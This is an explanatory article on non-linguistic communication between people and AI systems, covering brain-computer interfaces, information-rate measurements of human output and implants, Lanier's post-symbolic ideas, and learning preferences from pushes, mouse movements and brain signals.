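# Non-linguistic communication between humans and AI systems

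## What counts as a non-linguistic channel

Non-linguistic communication between people and AI systems is the exchange of information in a form other than the words and sentences of a language. People and AI still communicate mostly through language, with someone typing or speaking a request and a model answering in words. But a robot can also follow a pointing finger, an implant can detect a paralysed person's attempt to move a cursor, and an engineer can change a model's behaviour by editing the numbers inside it while it runs. More speculative proposals include delivering ideas directly into a person's brain, or passing on a whole experience instead of a description of one.

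The vocabulary comes from several fields and has not settled. *Empowering Human-Robot Communication through Non-linguistic Pathways* (Ringe, Zargham and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "non-linguistic" to robots. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier preferred "post-symbolic", which has a narrower meaning. ISO, the international standards body, published the first edition of its *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* only in September 2025.

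### Sender, receiver, code and direction

A channel has a sender, a receiver, a direction and a code, which links a signal to what it stands for. A channel is non-linguistic if its code does not put the content into the words or sentences of a language. This depends on the code rather than the body part or device used, so sign language is linguistic even though it uses the hands, and a scream is non-linguistic even when a microphone picks it up.

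A channel's direction matters because communication often works better one way than the other. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that explaining a system's decisions requires a channel from the system to the user, while giving the system knowledge requires a channel from the user to the system. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which can accept a new lemma from a user but cannot explain why it proposes one of its own.

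A neural interface, or brain-computer interface, is a device that connects a brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. A read channel takes information out of the brain, and a write channel puts information in by stimulating it. Some definitions include both channels. In the US National Library of Medicine's index entry *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2013), software either turns recorded signals into a command for a device or sends a feedback signal to the brain. Wolpaw's definition, which is the standard one, includes only the read channel, so it excludes devices that only stimulate the brain. In his definition, the system measures brain activity, extracts features such as the firing rates of individual neurons, and translates those features into commands.

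Definitions differ on whether a person must intend to send a signal. The European project BNCI Horizon 2020 gives two definitions of a brain-computer interface. The older one required users to choose to perform a mental task each time they wanted to send a message or command. The newer one drops that condition and so includes "passive" interfaces, which might detect a drop in alertness that the user never decided to report. The recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025 is broader still. It covers eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance, because these too can reveal a mental state even though no neural device collects them. It makes sense to count both deliberate and passive signals as channels, but people cannot withdraw or correct a message they did not know they had sent.

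The counterpart of brain activity in a model is its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A representation is a pattern of activity, in a brain or a model, that stands for something such as a face or a chess plan. People can read the words a model produces, but they need special tools to interpret the numbers. This matters for oversight, people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and why, and to correct or stop it.

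### New routes for words and new kinds of content

A device can give people a new way to express words, or it can convey something that was never in words. Progress in expressing words is easy to mistake for progress in non-linguistic communication.

Whether a channel is linguistic depends little on its medium. Signers use no sound or letters, yet signed languages have vocabulary and grammar like any other language. The United Nations' *Final report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2006) includes both spoken and signed languages in its definition of "language" for the UN disability convention. A camera that lets an AI system follow signing is therefore a linguistic channel.

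A brain-operated speller, which lets the user pick letters one at a time by detecting each choice from brain signals, is harder to classify. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan et al., 2026), a survey of attempts to turn brain activity into language, leaves spellers out of its main subject because the neural signal encodes a selection rather than a word. That is true of the signal, but the speller is still a linguistic channel because the message arrives as words. Typing is linguistic for the same reason, even though a keypress doesn't encode a word either. If the same electrodes controlled a wheelchair and the same selection meant "stop", the channel would be non-linguistic.

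Speech decoded from the brain is more clearly linguistic, because the user composes the words. The user tries to say a sentence, or says it inwardly, and a computer recovers it. One participant has used such a system independently at home over a long period.

A thumbs-up is non-linguistic. It is a symbol because it has a conventional meaning, but it contains no words and has no grammar for building larger messages. Its meaning often depends on language, however. For example, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer means very little to anyone who cannot see the answer.

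Diagrams vary in how much they rely on language. Chiatti and colleagues arrange the possible interfaces between people and AI along a spectrum from a network's raw internal activity to formal logic, with graphs and causal models in the middle, close to natural language. A rough test for a particular diagram is to remove its labels and see what information remains. A sketch of a bridge still shows where the bridge goes, but an organisation chart without names or job titles is nearly useless because most of its information was in the words.

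Image generation usually involves two channels to classify. The person types a description, and the model returns a picture. Only the picture is non-linguistic, so calling the whole exchange "visual communication" is misleading.

The last case is steering, in which researchers change what a model does by adding a concept vector to its internal activity while it runs. A concept vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to one concept. No words enter the model this way, even if the researchers used written examples to find the vector and keep a word as its label. Steering counts as a non-linguistic channel because it passes information about a concept from a person to a system in a nonverbal code, though a sceptic could fairly question the word "communication", since steering may be closer to turning a dial than to telling anyone anything.

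### Five levels

Yang and colleagues end their survey with five levels of what future brain interfaces might convey, ordered by what they call the depth of cognitive interfacing. They offer the levels as research targets, not as an established standard, and use one story about a river crossing to illustrate all five. Six of the nine authors work at a company named Uploading Inc.

| Level | What the person can convey | In the river story |
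|---|---|---|
| 1. Command | One action from a fixed set | The user selects "move" or "stop" to position a delivery robot beside the river |
| 2. Language | A sentence composed silently | "Build a bridge here" comes out as text or speech |
| 3. Meaning | An intention, before choosing any wording | Villagers should be able to cross while boats can still pass |
| 4. Scenario | A situation that unfolds over time | Villagers walk across, a cargo boat approaches, and rising water shrinks the gap beneath the bridge |
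| 5. Two-way exchange | As above, and the person also receives content in the brain | The AI proposes an opening bridge without sight or sound; the person sends back the idea of waiting areas on both banks |

Level 2 conveys language by a new route, so only levels 1 and 3 are non-linguistic, and the evidence for level 1 is much stronger. At level 1, people with the paralysing disease ALS have used a speller controlled through scalp electrodes at home for up to 18 months. Yang and colleagues place spellers at this level because they classify systems by the neural signal rather than the finished message. At level 3, they find relevant foundations but no demonstration that anyone can voluntarily express a meaning independently of its wording.

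A decoder that turns brain activity into a sentence with the right gist has not necessarily reached level 3, because the person may have been silently talking to themselves. In a test proposed by Yang and colleagues, a person views a wordless river scene and privately decides whether the boat should pass or be stopped. The scene is then removed and the decision is decoded. Afterwards, the person confirms the decision by choosing a picture, and learns only then which response goes with which picture. A decoded sentence counts as correct if it gets the relation right, whatever its wording, and as an error if it has the opposite meaning, even if it is fluent and on topic. During the trials, the person also performs either a task that interferes with inner speech or, for comparison, an equally difficult non-verbal task. If accuracy holds up when inner speech is verifiably disrupted, and carries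 over to goals the decoder never trained on, this would strengthen the case for wordless meaning but not prove it, since interference may leave some covert language intact.

Level 4 requires structure, meaning who acts, in what order, and what changes as a result. Yang and colleagues note that a realistic image or a three-dimensional object need not contain the scenario, whereas a plain sentence can. So a richer-looking output does not necessarily have a higher level.

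Yang and colleagues rightly call level 5 speculative. Researchers in this line of work have delivered only single bits to a brain. One person's decoded brain signal triggers magnetic stimulation of another person's brain, and the receiver either sees a flash of light or doesn't. Establishing level 5 would require a recipient to use neurally delivered content in a new judgement and return a meaningful revision that sham stimulation does not produce. Levels 1 to 4 concern how much a read channel can carry, whereas level 5 adds a write channel, which could be crude or rich regardless of how well the reading works. A higher level is also not always better. Yang and colleagues note that a reliable command interface may serve someone better than an unreliable scenario interface.

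### Licklider's desk and Lanier's worm

People wanted a closer connection to computers than typed text before nearly all of this hardware existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would before long be "coupled together very tightly". He meant close cooperation on problems, not brain implants. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted a machine that would do this work quickly enough to help while he was still formulating the problem.

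Licklider described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", a complaint that later writers took much further, but he thought the most serious obstacle might be the lack of a common language. People give each other goals, whereas the computers of 1960 needed every step spelled out. His proposed solutions were programs that could work out their own steps towards a stated goal, and ready-made routines that a user could call up by name and string together like words. He treated input and output equipment as a separate problem, and discussed a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw and write, large shared wall displays, and speech recognition, which he thought would need a vocabulary of around 2,000 words. Half of that equipment is for language, and models that accept a goal in plain English have since removed much of the language obstacle, so his work supports close cooperation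 between people and computers more than it supports communicating without words.

Lanier wanted to go beyond words. In *A Vintage Virtual Reality Interview* (Heilbrun and Lanier, 1988), he complains that language comes as "a stream of little discrete symbols" while the world is continuous. His alternative, post-symbolic communication, was for people in a shared virtual world to make things instead of describing them. *Riding the Giant Worm to Saturn* (Russell and Lanier, 1990) takes its title from an example in the interview. Anyone can say they are going to ride a giant worm to the rings of Saturn, but engineering the worm might take a century. On this view, symbols are a trick for sharing what we are too weak to build, whereas in virtual reality people can simply make the worm.

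This needs a tool for building worlds as fast as people talk, which Lanier admitted did not exist. Generative models now partly meet that need, but people usually get a scene from one by typing a description, the step he hoped to skip. He was also thinking of communication between people, with the computer as the medium. Plurality's *Post-Symbolic Communication*, a chapter of an online book, later stretched the term to cover neural interfaces and the direct sharing of thoughts. Lanier's category is in one respect stricter than "non-linguistic", since he counted gestures and pictures as symbols too, which would exclude a thumbs-up. He allowed that the idea might be "a path wrongly taken", and decades later, in an interview with The Creative Process, he described it as what he had been going for when he was young.

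His most practical example is an architect showing a client around a virtual building. The client says "let's move this window over" and moves it. The example is good partly because the client speaks as well as gestures. Moving the window shows exactly where it should go, which would be tedious to describe, but the word "let's" makes the move a proposal. Without that word, the architect might take the move for a decision, an accident or a joke.

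### What language already provides

Any new channel has to compete with language, and one of language's advantages is shared convention. Two English speakers, or a person and a model trained on English, have a huge number of agreed meanings before they exchange a word. By contrast, the flashes of light in the brain-to-brain experiments carried a bit only because the experimenters had arranged a binary code in advance.

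Language also allows composition, the building of new messages out of known parts. People can understand the sentence about the giant worm without having seen it before. Composition also gives people "not", "if" and "unless", which are hard to draw. Lanier in effect conceded this advantage when he said he wanted his virtual worlds to have the "spontaneous composability of language".

Repair, or clearing up a misunderstanding, is easy to overlook because people do it constantly. A listener asks what you meant, and you put it differently. Licklider included a version of this in the desk he imagined. As the user wrote by hand, the computer would print its reading of each character on the same spot, so the user could catch a mistake before it went any further. If a channel has no way to return this kind of feedback, the sender can only guess what the receiver understood.

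Language can also leave a record, and typed messages do so automatically. A third person can read them later without help from either party. People can also log electrode signals or a model's internal activity, but a reader needs a decoder to interpret the log and has to trust that decoder, which weakens oversight.

*Post-Symbolic Communication*, though enthusiastic about telepathy, adds that speech and text make the sender put a thought into words before sending it, which leaves time to reflect or to keep the thought private. A channel that doesn't require words removes this pause unless its designers build in a substitute. For example, Yang and colleagues describe an inner-speech decoder that activates only when the user deliberately produces a keyword.

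## Is language too slow for working with AI?

The best-known complaint about using language to work with AI is that it is slow. Elon Musk has said that the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is a connection fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote these remarks and argue that he is wrong.

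Musk made his case informally. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. People put out information slowly, because speech and fingers are slow.
2. AI systems put out information far faster.
3. The gap will leave people marginal, or unable to direct AI.
4. A faster channel between brain and computer would close the gap.

These are mostly claims about quantities, so testing them requires a way to measure information.

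### Bits and choices

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of four equally likely options is equivalent to answering two such questions, so it conveys 2 bits. In general, picking one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits. An answer conveys less information if the receiver could mostly have guessed it. A channel's information rate is the number of bits it conveys per second.

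Many brain-computer interfaces let the user pick from a fixed set of options, and sometimes register the wrong one. Researchers usually score them with a formula from Wolpaw, who also wrote the standard definition of these devices:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

B is the number of bits per choice, N is the number of options, and P is the probability that the system registers the option the user meant. A system that never made mistakes would convey log₂ N bits per choice. The other two terms are negative and account for the information lost to errors, since the receiver can't be sure whether a choice is right or, if it is wrong, which other option the user wanted.

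With four options and 90 per cent accuracy, B is 2 − 0.14 − 0.49, or about 1.37 bits per choice. At 30 choices a minute, that is about 0.69 bits per second. Perfect accuracy would give 2 bits per choice, so the errors remove nearly a third of the information. At 25 per cent accuracy, which the system could reach by guessing, B is zero.

### Why the formula fails for free language

Wolpaw's formula is correct only if the user is equally likely to want each option and, when the system errs, each wrong option is equally likely. These assumptions may be close enough for four arrows on a screen, but they are badly wrong for letters and words, since some are far more common than others. *Translating neural signals to text using a Brain-Machine Interface* (2019) adds that scoring text letter by letter gives credit to a wrong string for sharing letters with the right one, even if the wrong string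 is nonsense or changes the meaning.

The fixed set of options is a bigger problem. Someone speaking freely may want a word that the decoder doesn't have. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding*, proposed an information-based score for decoders that produce continuous text, but it too measures information only within a set vocabulary. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, deal with the missing words through a quantity called open-vocabulary mutual information, or OVMI:

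OVMI = C × I

C is the probability that a word the person wants is in the decoder's vocabulary, and I is the average information the decoder conveys about such a word. To calculate C, Jayalath and colleagues have to assume what people want to say, and they mostly use word frequencies from British film and television subtitles.

In their example, a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. One decoder knows only 50 of them but always decodes those correctly, and another knows all 1,000 but is right only half the time. The first decoder conveys 5.6 bits when it knows the intended word, but that happens only 5 per cent of the time, so its OVMI is 0.28 bits per intended word. The second decoder's OVMI is 3.98 bits, so ranking the two by accuracy would put them in the wrong order.

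How much information a speech implant conveys depends heavily on what its user wants to say. Jayalath and colleagues estimate that a 50-word system from 2021 conveyed 4.7 per cent of the word information in general spoken English, as represented by subtitles, while a 125,000-word system from 2024 conveyed 93.7 per cent. When they replace the subtitles with a list of 36 core words for people who use communication aids, the older system's score rises to 30.7 per cent.

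OVMI does not account for users who paraphrase to get around a missing word. It also treats each word in isolation, although context makes many words easy to guess. Because it is measured in bits per word, it must be multiplied by the number of words per second to give an information rate.

### How fast people are

The usual figure for speech is about 39 bits per second, which Christophe Coupé and colleagues published in 2019 after studying 17 languages. They estimated how hard it is to predict the next syllable in each language, then multiplied that by the number of syllables people speak per second. CNRS News' *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* gives the range as 5 to 8 bits per syllable. Languages that are spoken faster tend to carry less information per syllable, so the overall rates are roughly similar. Dan Dediu, one of Coupé's co-authors, told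 Language Magazine that Japanese and Spanish speakers produce about 50 per cent more syllables per second than Vietnamese and Thai speakers.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour in general carries only about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. An expert typist copying a manuscript types about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the same typing would carry almost 48 bits per second. But typists rely on the predictability, and slow down drastically when they have to copy random characters. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings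 of letters in the next second, and 1,000 possibilities is about 10 bits.

The difference between 39 and 10 bits per second comes partly from how information is counted. A listener can predict much of the next syllable from the words so far, and anything predictable carries no information. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second for speech at the level of words, compared with 39 at the level of sounds. Zheng and Meister also get 13 when they apply the typist calculation to someone narrating at 160 words a minute.

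That small gain over typing is evidence against Musk's explanation of why people are slow. If fingers were the main obstacle, the voice should do much better. Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder inspected one for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds comes to about 18. Their survey also includes these rates:

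| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Expert Tetris | about 7 |
| Professional StarCraft, a fast strategy game | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10" is therefore a loose description of a range that reaches 50 bits per second. Some estimates are below 10. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, a high-level process that works across different senses and tasks. All of these figures are far below the rates of ordinary digital connections.

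### Objections to the 10-bit figure

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises a published objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the central nervous system's neurons and most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei has called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

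In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimates how much information movement might add. Describing the posture of 14 major joint groups ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, takes about 465 bits per second. This is an upper limit, because joints move together and one posture largely predicts the next. Angle works for the implant company Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in high data rates, but he accepts that people perform tasks at under 50 bits per second. He argues that they don't want their senses and movements limited to that rate. For example, someone with a robotic arm may want to move it themselves rather than tell it what to fetch.

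This objection matters a great deal for prosthetic limbs but much less for Musk's argument, because a person telling an AI system what to do is acting deliberately. The movements that keep them balanced while they speak are not part of the message.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) raises the possibility of a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, which would help Musk more. Existing measurements don't rule this out, because they all come from people acting through their bodies on a fixed task. The cube and card figures make such a stream less likely, since people take in information about as slowly as they act on it, but those figures also depend on memory and on a later performance. Nobody has measured such a stream directly. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit on conscious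 thought.

### What implants have achieved

Cursor control is a direct test, because an implant bypasses the hand. In a 2017 Stanford study, three participants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface* reports that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first implant recipient, reached 9.51 bits per second in 2024 with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active. Neuralink's record as of October 2026 is 11.32, according to Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026).

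Neuralink says the new record beats most able-bodied people, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts typical mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second. Other tests give lower mouse figures. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for the mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for the Brainfingers interface. Scores from different pointing tests can't be compared directly, so these lower figures don't show that Neuralink's users are twice as fast as people with a mouse.

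An implant that matches a mouse is an enormous gain for someone who can't move their hands, but not much of an advance for someone who already has a mouse. Musk has predicted that implants will beat the old records by orders of magnitude, but Neuralink's best score rose by only about a fifth between July 2024 and October 2026. This small rise is consistent with the user's own speed becoming the limit, though the test may also be holding the scores down. Neuralink has demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target, which should help separate the two explanations because the cursor no longer has to cross the screen.

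Results from speech implants so far support the same conclusion. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that one man with ALS averaged 56 words a minute at home, which is under 5 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method.

Much larger numbers in company announcements usually measure something else. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but this benchmark measures how much information the device can collect and doesn't show that a person can form intentions at that rate. Jiang separates the capacity of the hardware, the brain states a decoder can distinguish, and the messages a person has selected and confirmed. More electrodes increase the capacity and can improve the decoding, but they don't necessarily help anyone decide what to say next.

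As decoding improves, confirmation may even become a bigger share of the user's work. Jiang notes that the brain's language system may activate a word that is only one of several candidates, and that a person may prepare an action and then cancel it. A decoder that picks up more of these signals gives the user more to accept or reject. It can still save time by guessing a word before the user finishes producing it, so Jiang expects real gains that shrink as capacity grows. Zheng and Meister bluntly suggest that Musk use a telephone, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

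### Whether speed decides who is in charge

Musk is right that machines are faster. Zheng and Meister point out that tournaments let AI systems play StarCraft against people only if the systems are slowed to a rate of actions that a human can sustain. But the size of the gap is a problem for his solution. If a machine works thousands of times faster than its user, even quadrupling the user's output barely narrows the gap.

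The gap may not make people marginal, because directing a system doesn't require keeping up with it. In Jiang's example, a skilled cube solver makes only a few high-level decisions a second, and the rest relies on practised movements, touch and the mechanism of the cube. Similarly, people who share a language, a history and a situation need to say only what is new, so a few words can convey a lot. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robotic exoskeleton "sip beer" and leaving it to work out the movements. An instruction to stop can matter more than everything else the user sends that day, even though it may carry only one bit.

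A better version of Musk's worry is that when a system works out everything the user left unsaid, it makes choices the user never considered. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 choices in an hour that its user would care about, and the user needs 10 seconds to assess each one. Checking them all would take nearly three hours. Approving or rejecting a choice takes only one bit, so a faster way to send the answer would save almost no time. The user would spend those hours understanding the choices. Carl Shulman, who has written about the prospects for advanced AI, also regards thinking speed as the limit.

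Sending information into the brain faster may not help, because the optic nerve can already carry far more than anyone can attend to. Zheng and Meister estimate its capacity at up to about 100 million bits per second. A good summary or diagram can make an AI's work quicker to check, but it does so by leaving things out.

### Slow, vague or impossible to say

Some people find language inadequate for working with AI because it is vague, not because it is slow. A user who asks an image model for a "warmer" picture might want redder colours, a friendlier mood or a summer scene, and sending the word faster would not clarify which. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* describes why languages remain somewhat vague. A language with a single expression would be simple but uninformative, while one with a separate expression for every possible thought would be informative but very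 complex. Many researchers think natural languages are close to the best available compromises.

A faster channel reduces vagueness only indirectly, by giving the user time for a longer description or another round of corrections. A different form of communication can do more. For example, circling part of a picture shows which part the user means, much as Lanier's client moves a window to show the architect where it should go. If the user hasn't decided what "warmer" means, they have no precise message to send, and they may do better to look at a few versions and choose.

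Other content seems hard to put into words however much time the speaker has. Someone who can't describe a tune can hum it. Humming is no faster than talking, but it works because it uses a different code. Angle makes a similar point about experiences: reading about the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit response. A blind, paralysed player with a camera and a robotic assistant could play by answering "left" or "right". Those answers would convey everything the game requires, but the player would not experience throwing the ball.

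## Learning what people want from gestures, corrections and brain signals

People reveal a lot about what they want without describing it. They push a robot's arm aside, frown at a wrong turn or stop reading an answer halfway through, often without meaning to communicate anything. Value learning is the attempt to infer people's preferences from such evidence so that an AI system can act on them. The same behaviour can have many causes, so a system needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour before it can infer preferences from what people do.

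### Behaviour as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and someone who demonstrates a task could have moved in countless other ways. The robot translates each option into something it could do itself. Switching it off corresponds to following its path so far and then staying still, while leaving it on corresponds to following the whole path it had planned. If the person switches it off, they probably prefer stopping to whatever it was about to do.

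The model allows for mistakes by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the better outcome:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here r stands for the person's preferences, which give every outcome a score called its reward. P(c | r) is the probability that someone with those preferences chooses option c, ψ(c) is the robot behaviour c corresponds to, and the sum runs over all the options. β describes how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always pick the best option. An option's probability rises exponentially with its reward, relative to the other options.

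Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop and its user pushes it to one side. The robot is considering two hypotheses about what the user cares about, with these rewards:

| Hypothesis | Carry on over the laptop | Go around the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop's safety matters | 0 | 2 |
| Only speed matters | 1 | 0 |

Pushing corresponds to going around, and doing nothing to carrying on. With β = 1, a user who cares about the laptop would push with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(0)), or 88 per cent. A user who cares only about speed would push with probability exp(0)/(exp(0) + exp(1)), or 27 per cent. If the robot initially assigns the hypotheses equal probability, then after one push Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77 per cent, that the laptop matters. A second push would raise it to 91 per cent.

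If the user had done nothing, the probability would have fallen to 14 per cent. That would be a bad inference if the user was looking at their phone. The robot would also go wrong if the user pushed the arm because it was about to hit their elbow, since neither hypothesis accounts for that reason. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse set of preferences than a designer could have written by hand. An overconfident robot would also learn little from the push. If it began 99 per cent sure that only speed mattered, it would still be 97 per cent sure afterwards.

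A push changes the position of a robot's arm at one moment, but the robot has to infer what it implies for the rest of the movement. In one method that Jeon and colleagues describe, the robot smoothly bends its planned path to pass through the new position, then compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced. A demonstration usually gives the robot more information, because the person chose it over every other way of doing the task. In the group's simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and asking people to compare two paths became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

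The same formula applies to words. A robot can treat "Avoid the rug" as a choice from the things a person might have said, and combine it with a push by multiplying the probabilities of the two signals, provided they are independent given the person's preferences. So non-verbal evidence can add to an instruction without replacing it.

### Eyes, hands and faces

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that only 1 to 3 per cent of chatbot users ever click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives companies a reason to want other evidence of what users prefer. The team recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 paid online workers as they questioned language models. In 695 cases the workers saw two answers side by side and chose one. A program given only the text predicted their choice 55 per cent of the time, barely better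 than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent.

Mouse data was more useful than eye-tracking data, partly because people have to scroll to read a long answer and tend to finish answers they like. When Chang and colleagues used the predictions to train eight small language models, mouse data alone gave the best results. An AI judge scored the models' answers 0.35 points higher on a ten-point scale after this training than before. Training on the workers' explicit choices raised scores by only 0.11 points.

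That is the most favourable comparison with ratings in this line of work, but the two kinds of data were not used in the same way. The mouse-based predictions came with a confidence level, so training could put more weight on the clear cases, while the explicit choices had no confidence level and were used with a different training method. Asking the workers how strongly they preferred an answer might have narrowed the gap. The predictor also needed those same explicit choices to learn what mouse movements meant.

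Facial expressions are a more obvious source of feedback, although the law restricts emotion recognition in some settings. Microsoft's *Project Rumi* analyses a user's face and voice with separate models and adds the detected cues to the text of a prompt, but Microsoft gives no results. In earlier robot experiments, an agent treated a happy face as a reward and a sad one as a punishment. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues point out in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) that some of these systems need people to adjust their expressions deliberately. That makes the signal clearer, but the person is then sending a message instead of just reacting.

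### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential is a characteristic change in the brain's electrical activity when a person notices an error, including one made by a machine they are watching. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect it through electrodes on the scalp. The response is involuntary, so in principle someone could correct a robot just by watching it.

The early experiments were small. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) describes an agent that learned from brain signals to navigate environments with 8 and 13 locations. These environments were small because human feedback was hard to collect. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) moved on to three navigation games and replaced button presses with error-related potentials.

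In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability that a brain recording contained an error response, and the arm received a higher reward when that probability was low. The decoder's accuracy was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent across 12 people. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. It succeeded in 54 per cent when trained with a detailed reward written by a programmer, and in none when it was rewarded only for finishing and penalised for collisions.

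This is good evidence that a robot can learn from noisy feedback, but weak evidence that the robot learned what anyone wanted. The brain recordings came from an older dataset in which participants had watched a different robot, so they could not have been reacting to how close the simulated arm came to the cereal box. The study also compared brain signals with programmed rewards, so it doesn't show how they compare with pressing a button.

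Giving the decoded error signal too much weight can make a robot perform worse. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a moderate weight raised a robot's success rate from 22 to 37 per cent, but a higher weight lowered it to 14 per cent. Kim got the best results from the highest weight tested, so no setting obviously works everywhere. Success varied greatly from run to run in both experiments.

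Blood flow in the brain is another signal. Santaniello and colleagues measured it in 25 people, using a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain, while they watched or controlled a robot and two simple games. The researchers tested whether programs could tell good performance from bad using the recordings alone. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 67 per cent for two levels of performance and 46 per cent for three. Calibrating the programs with a little data from each new person improved the scores substantially. Blood flow lags behind events by 5 to 7 seconds, so a robot may have started a different action before the signal appears.

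A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used fNIRS recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot. The signal helped when the researchers used it to adjust the robot's estimates of how well each action would turn out in the long run, but had little or no effect when they added it to the reward. The gains shrank when they deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so the robot was probably learning from the decoded signal. They left the comparison with other kinds of human feedback to future work.

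*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to an everyday use of AI. Ten people each looked at 130 generated images and pressed a button to indicate whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted the answer from EEG with 80.7 per cent accuracy, using activity that ended 0.3 seconds before the press. In a further test, whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model examined the image, rewrote the prompt and tried again. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied the user rose from 65 to 92 per cent.

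Much of that improvement may have come from the extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images with the first ones, but a model that can inspect its own picture and rewrite the prompt might do better on a second try regardless of the user's brain signals. They argue that steady gains over five rounds rule out random restarts, but informed rewriting could also produce steady gains. A better test would trigger the same number of rewrites at random, or with the button.

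### Long's proposals for alignment

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long sketched several ways that brain data might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Many of the ideas came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. All of the proposals require only reading brain activity, and Long thought existing non-invasive devices might be enough, though he was unsure how good the recordings would have to be.

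One proposal is to train models to imitate people's thinking as well as their text. A model might learn to write the same sentences as a person but produce them through a different process, and then behave differently in a new situation. If it also had to predict some of the person's brain activity, it might learn more of how the person reached the answer. Researchers have since trained models to match brain activity for other purposes, but matching it doesn't guarantee the same reasoning.

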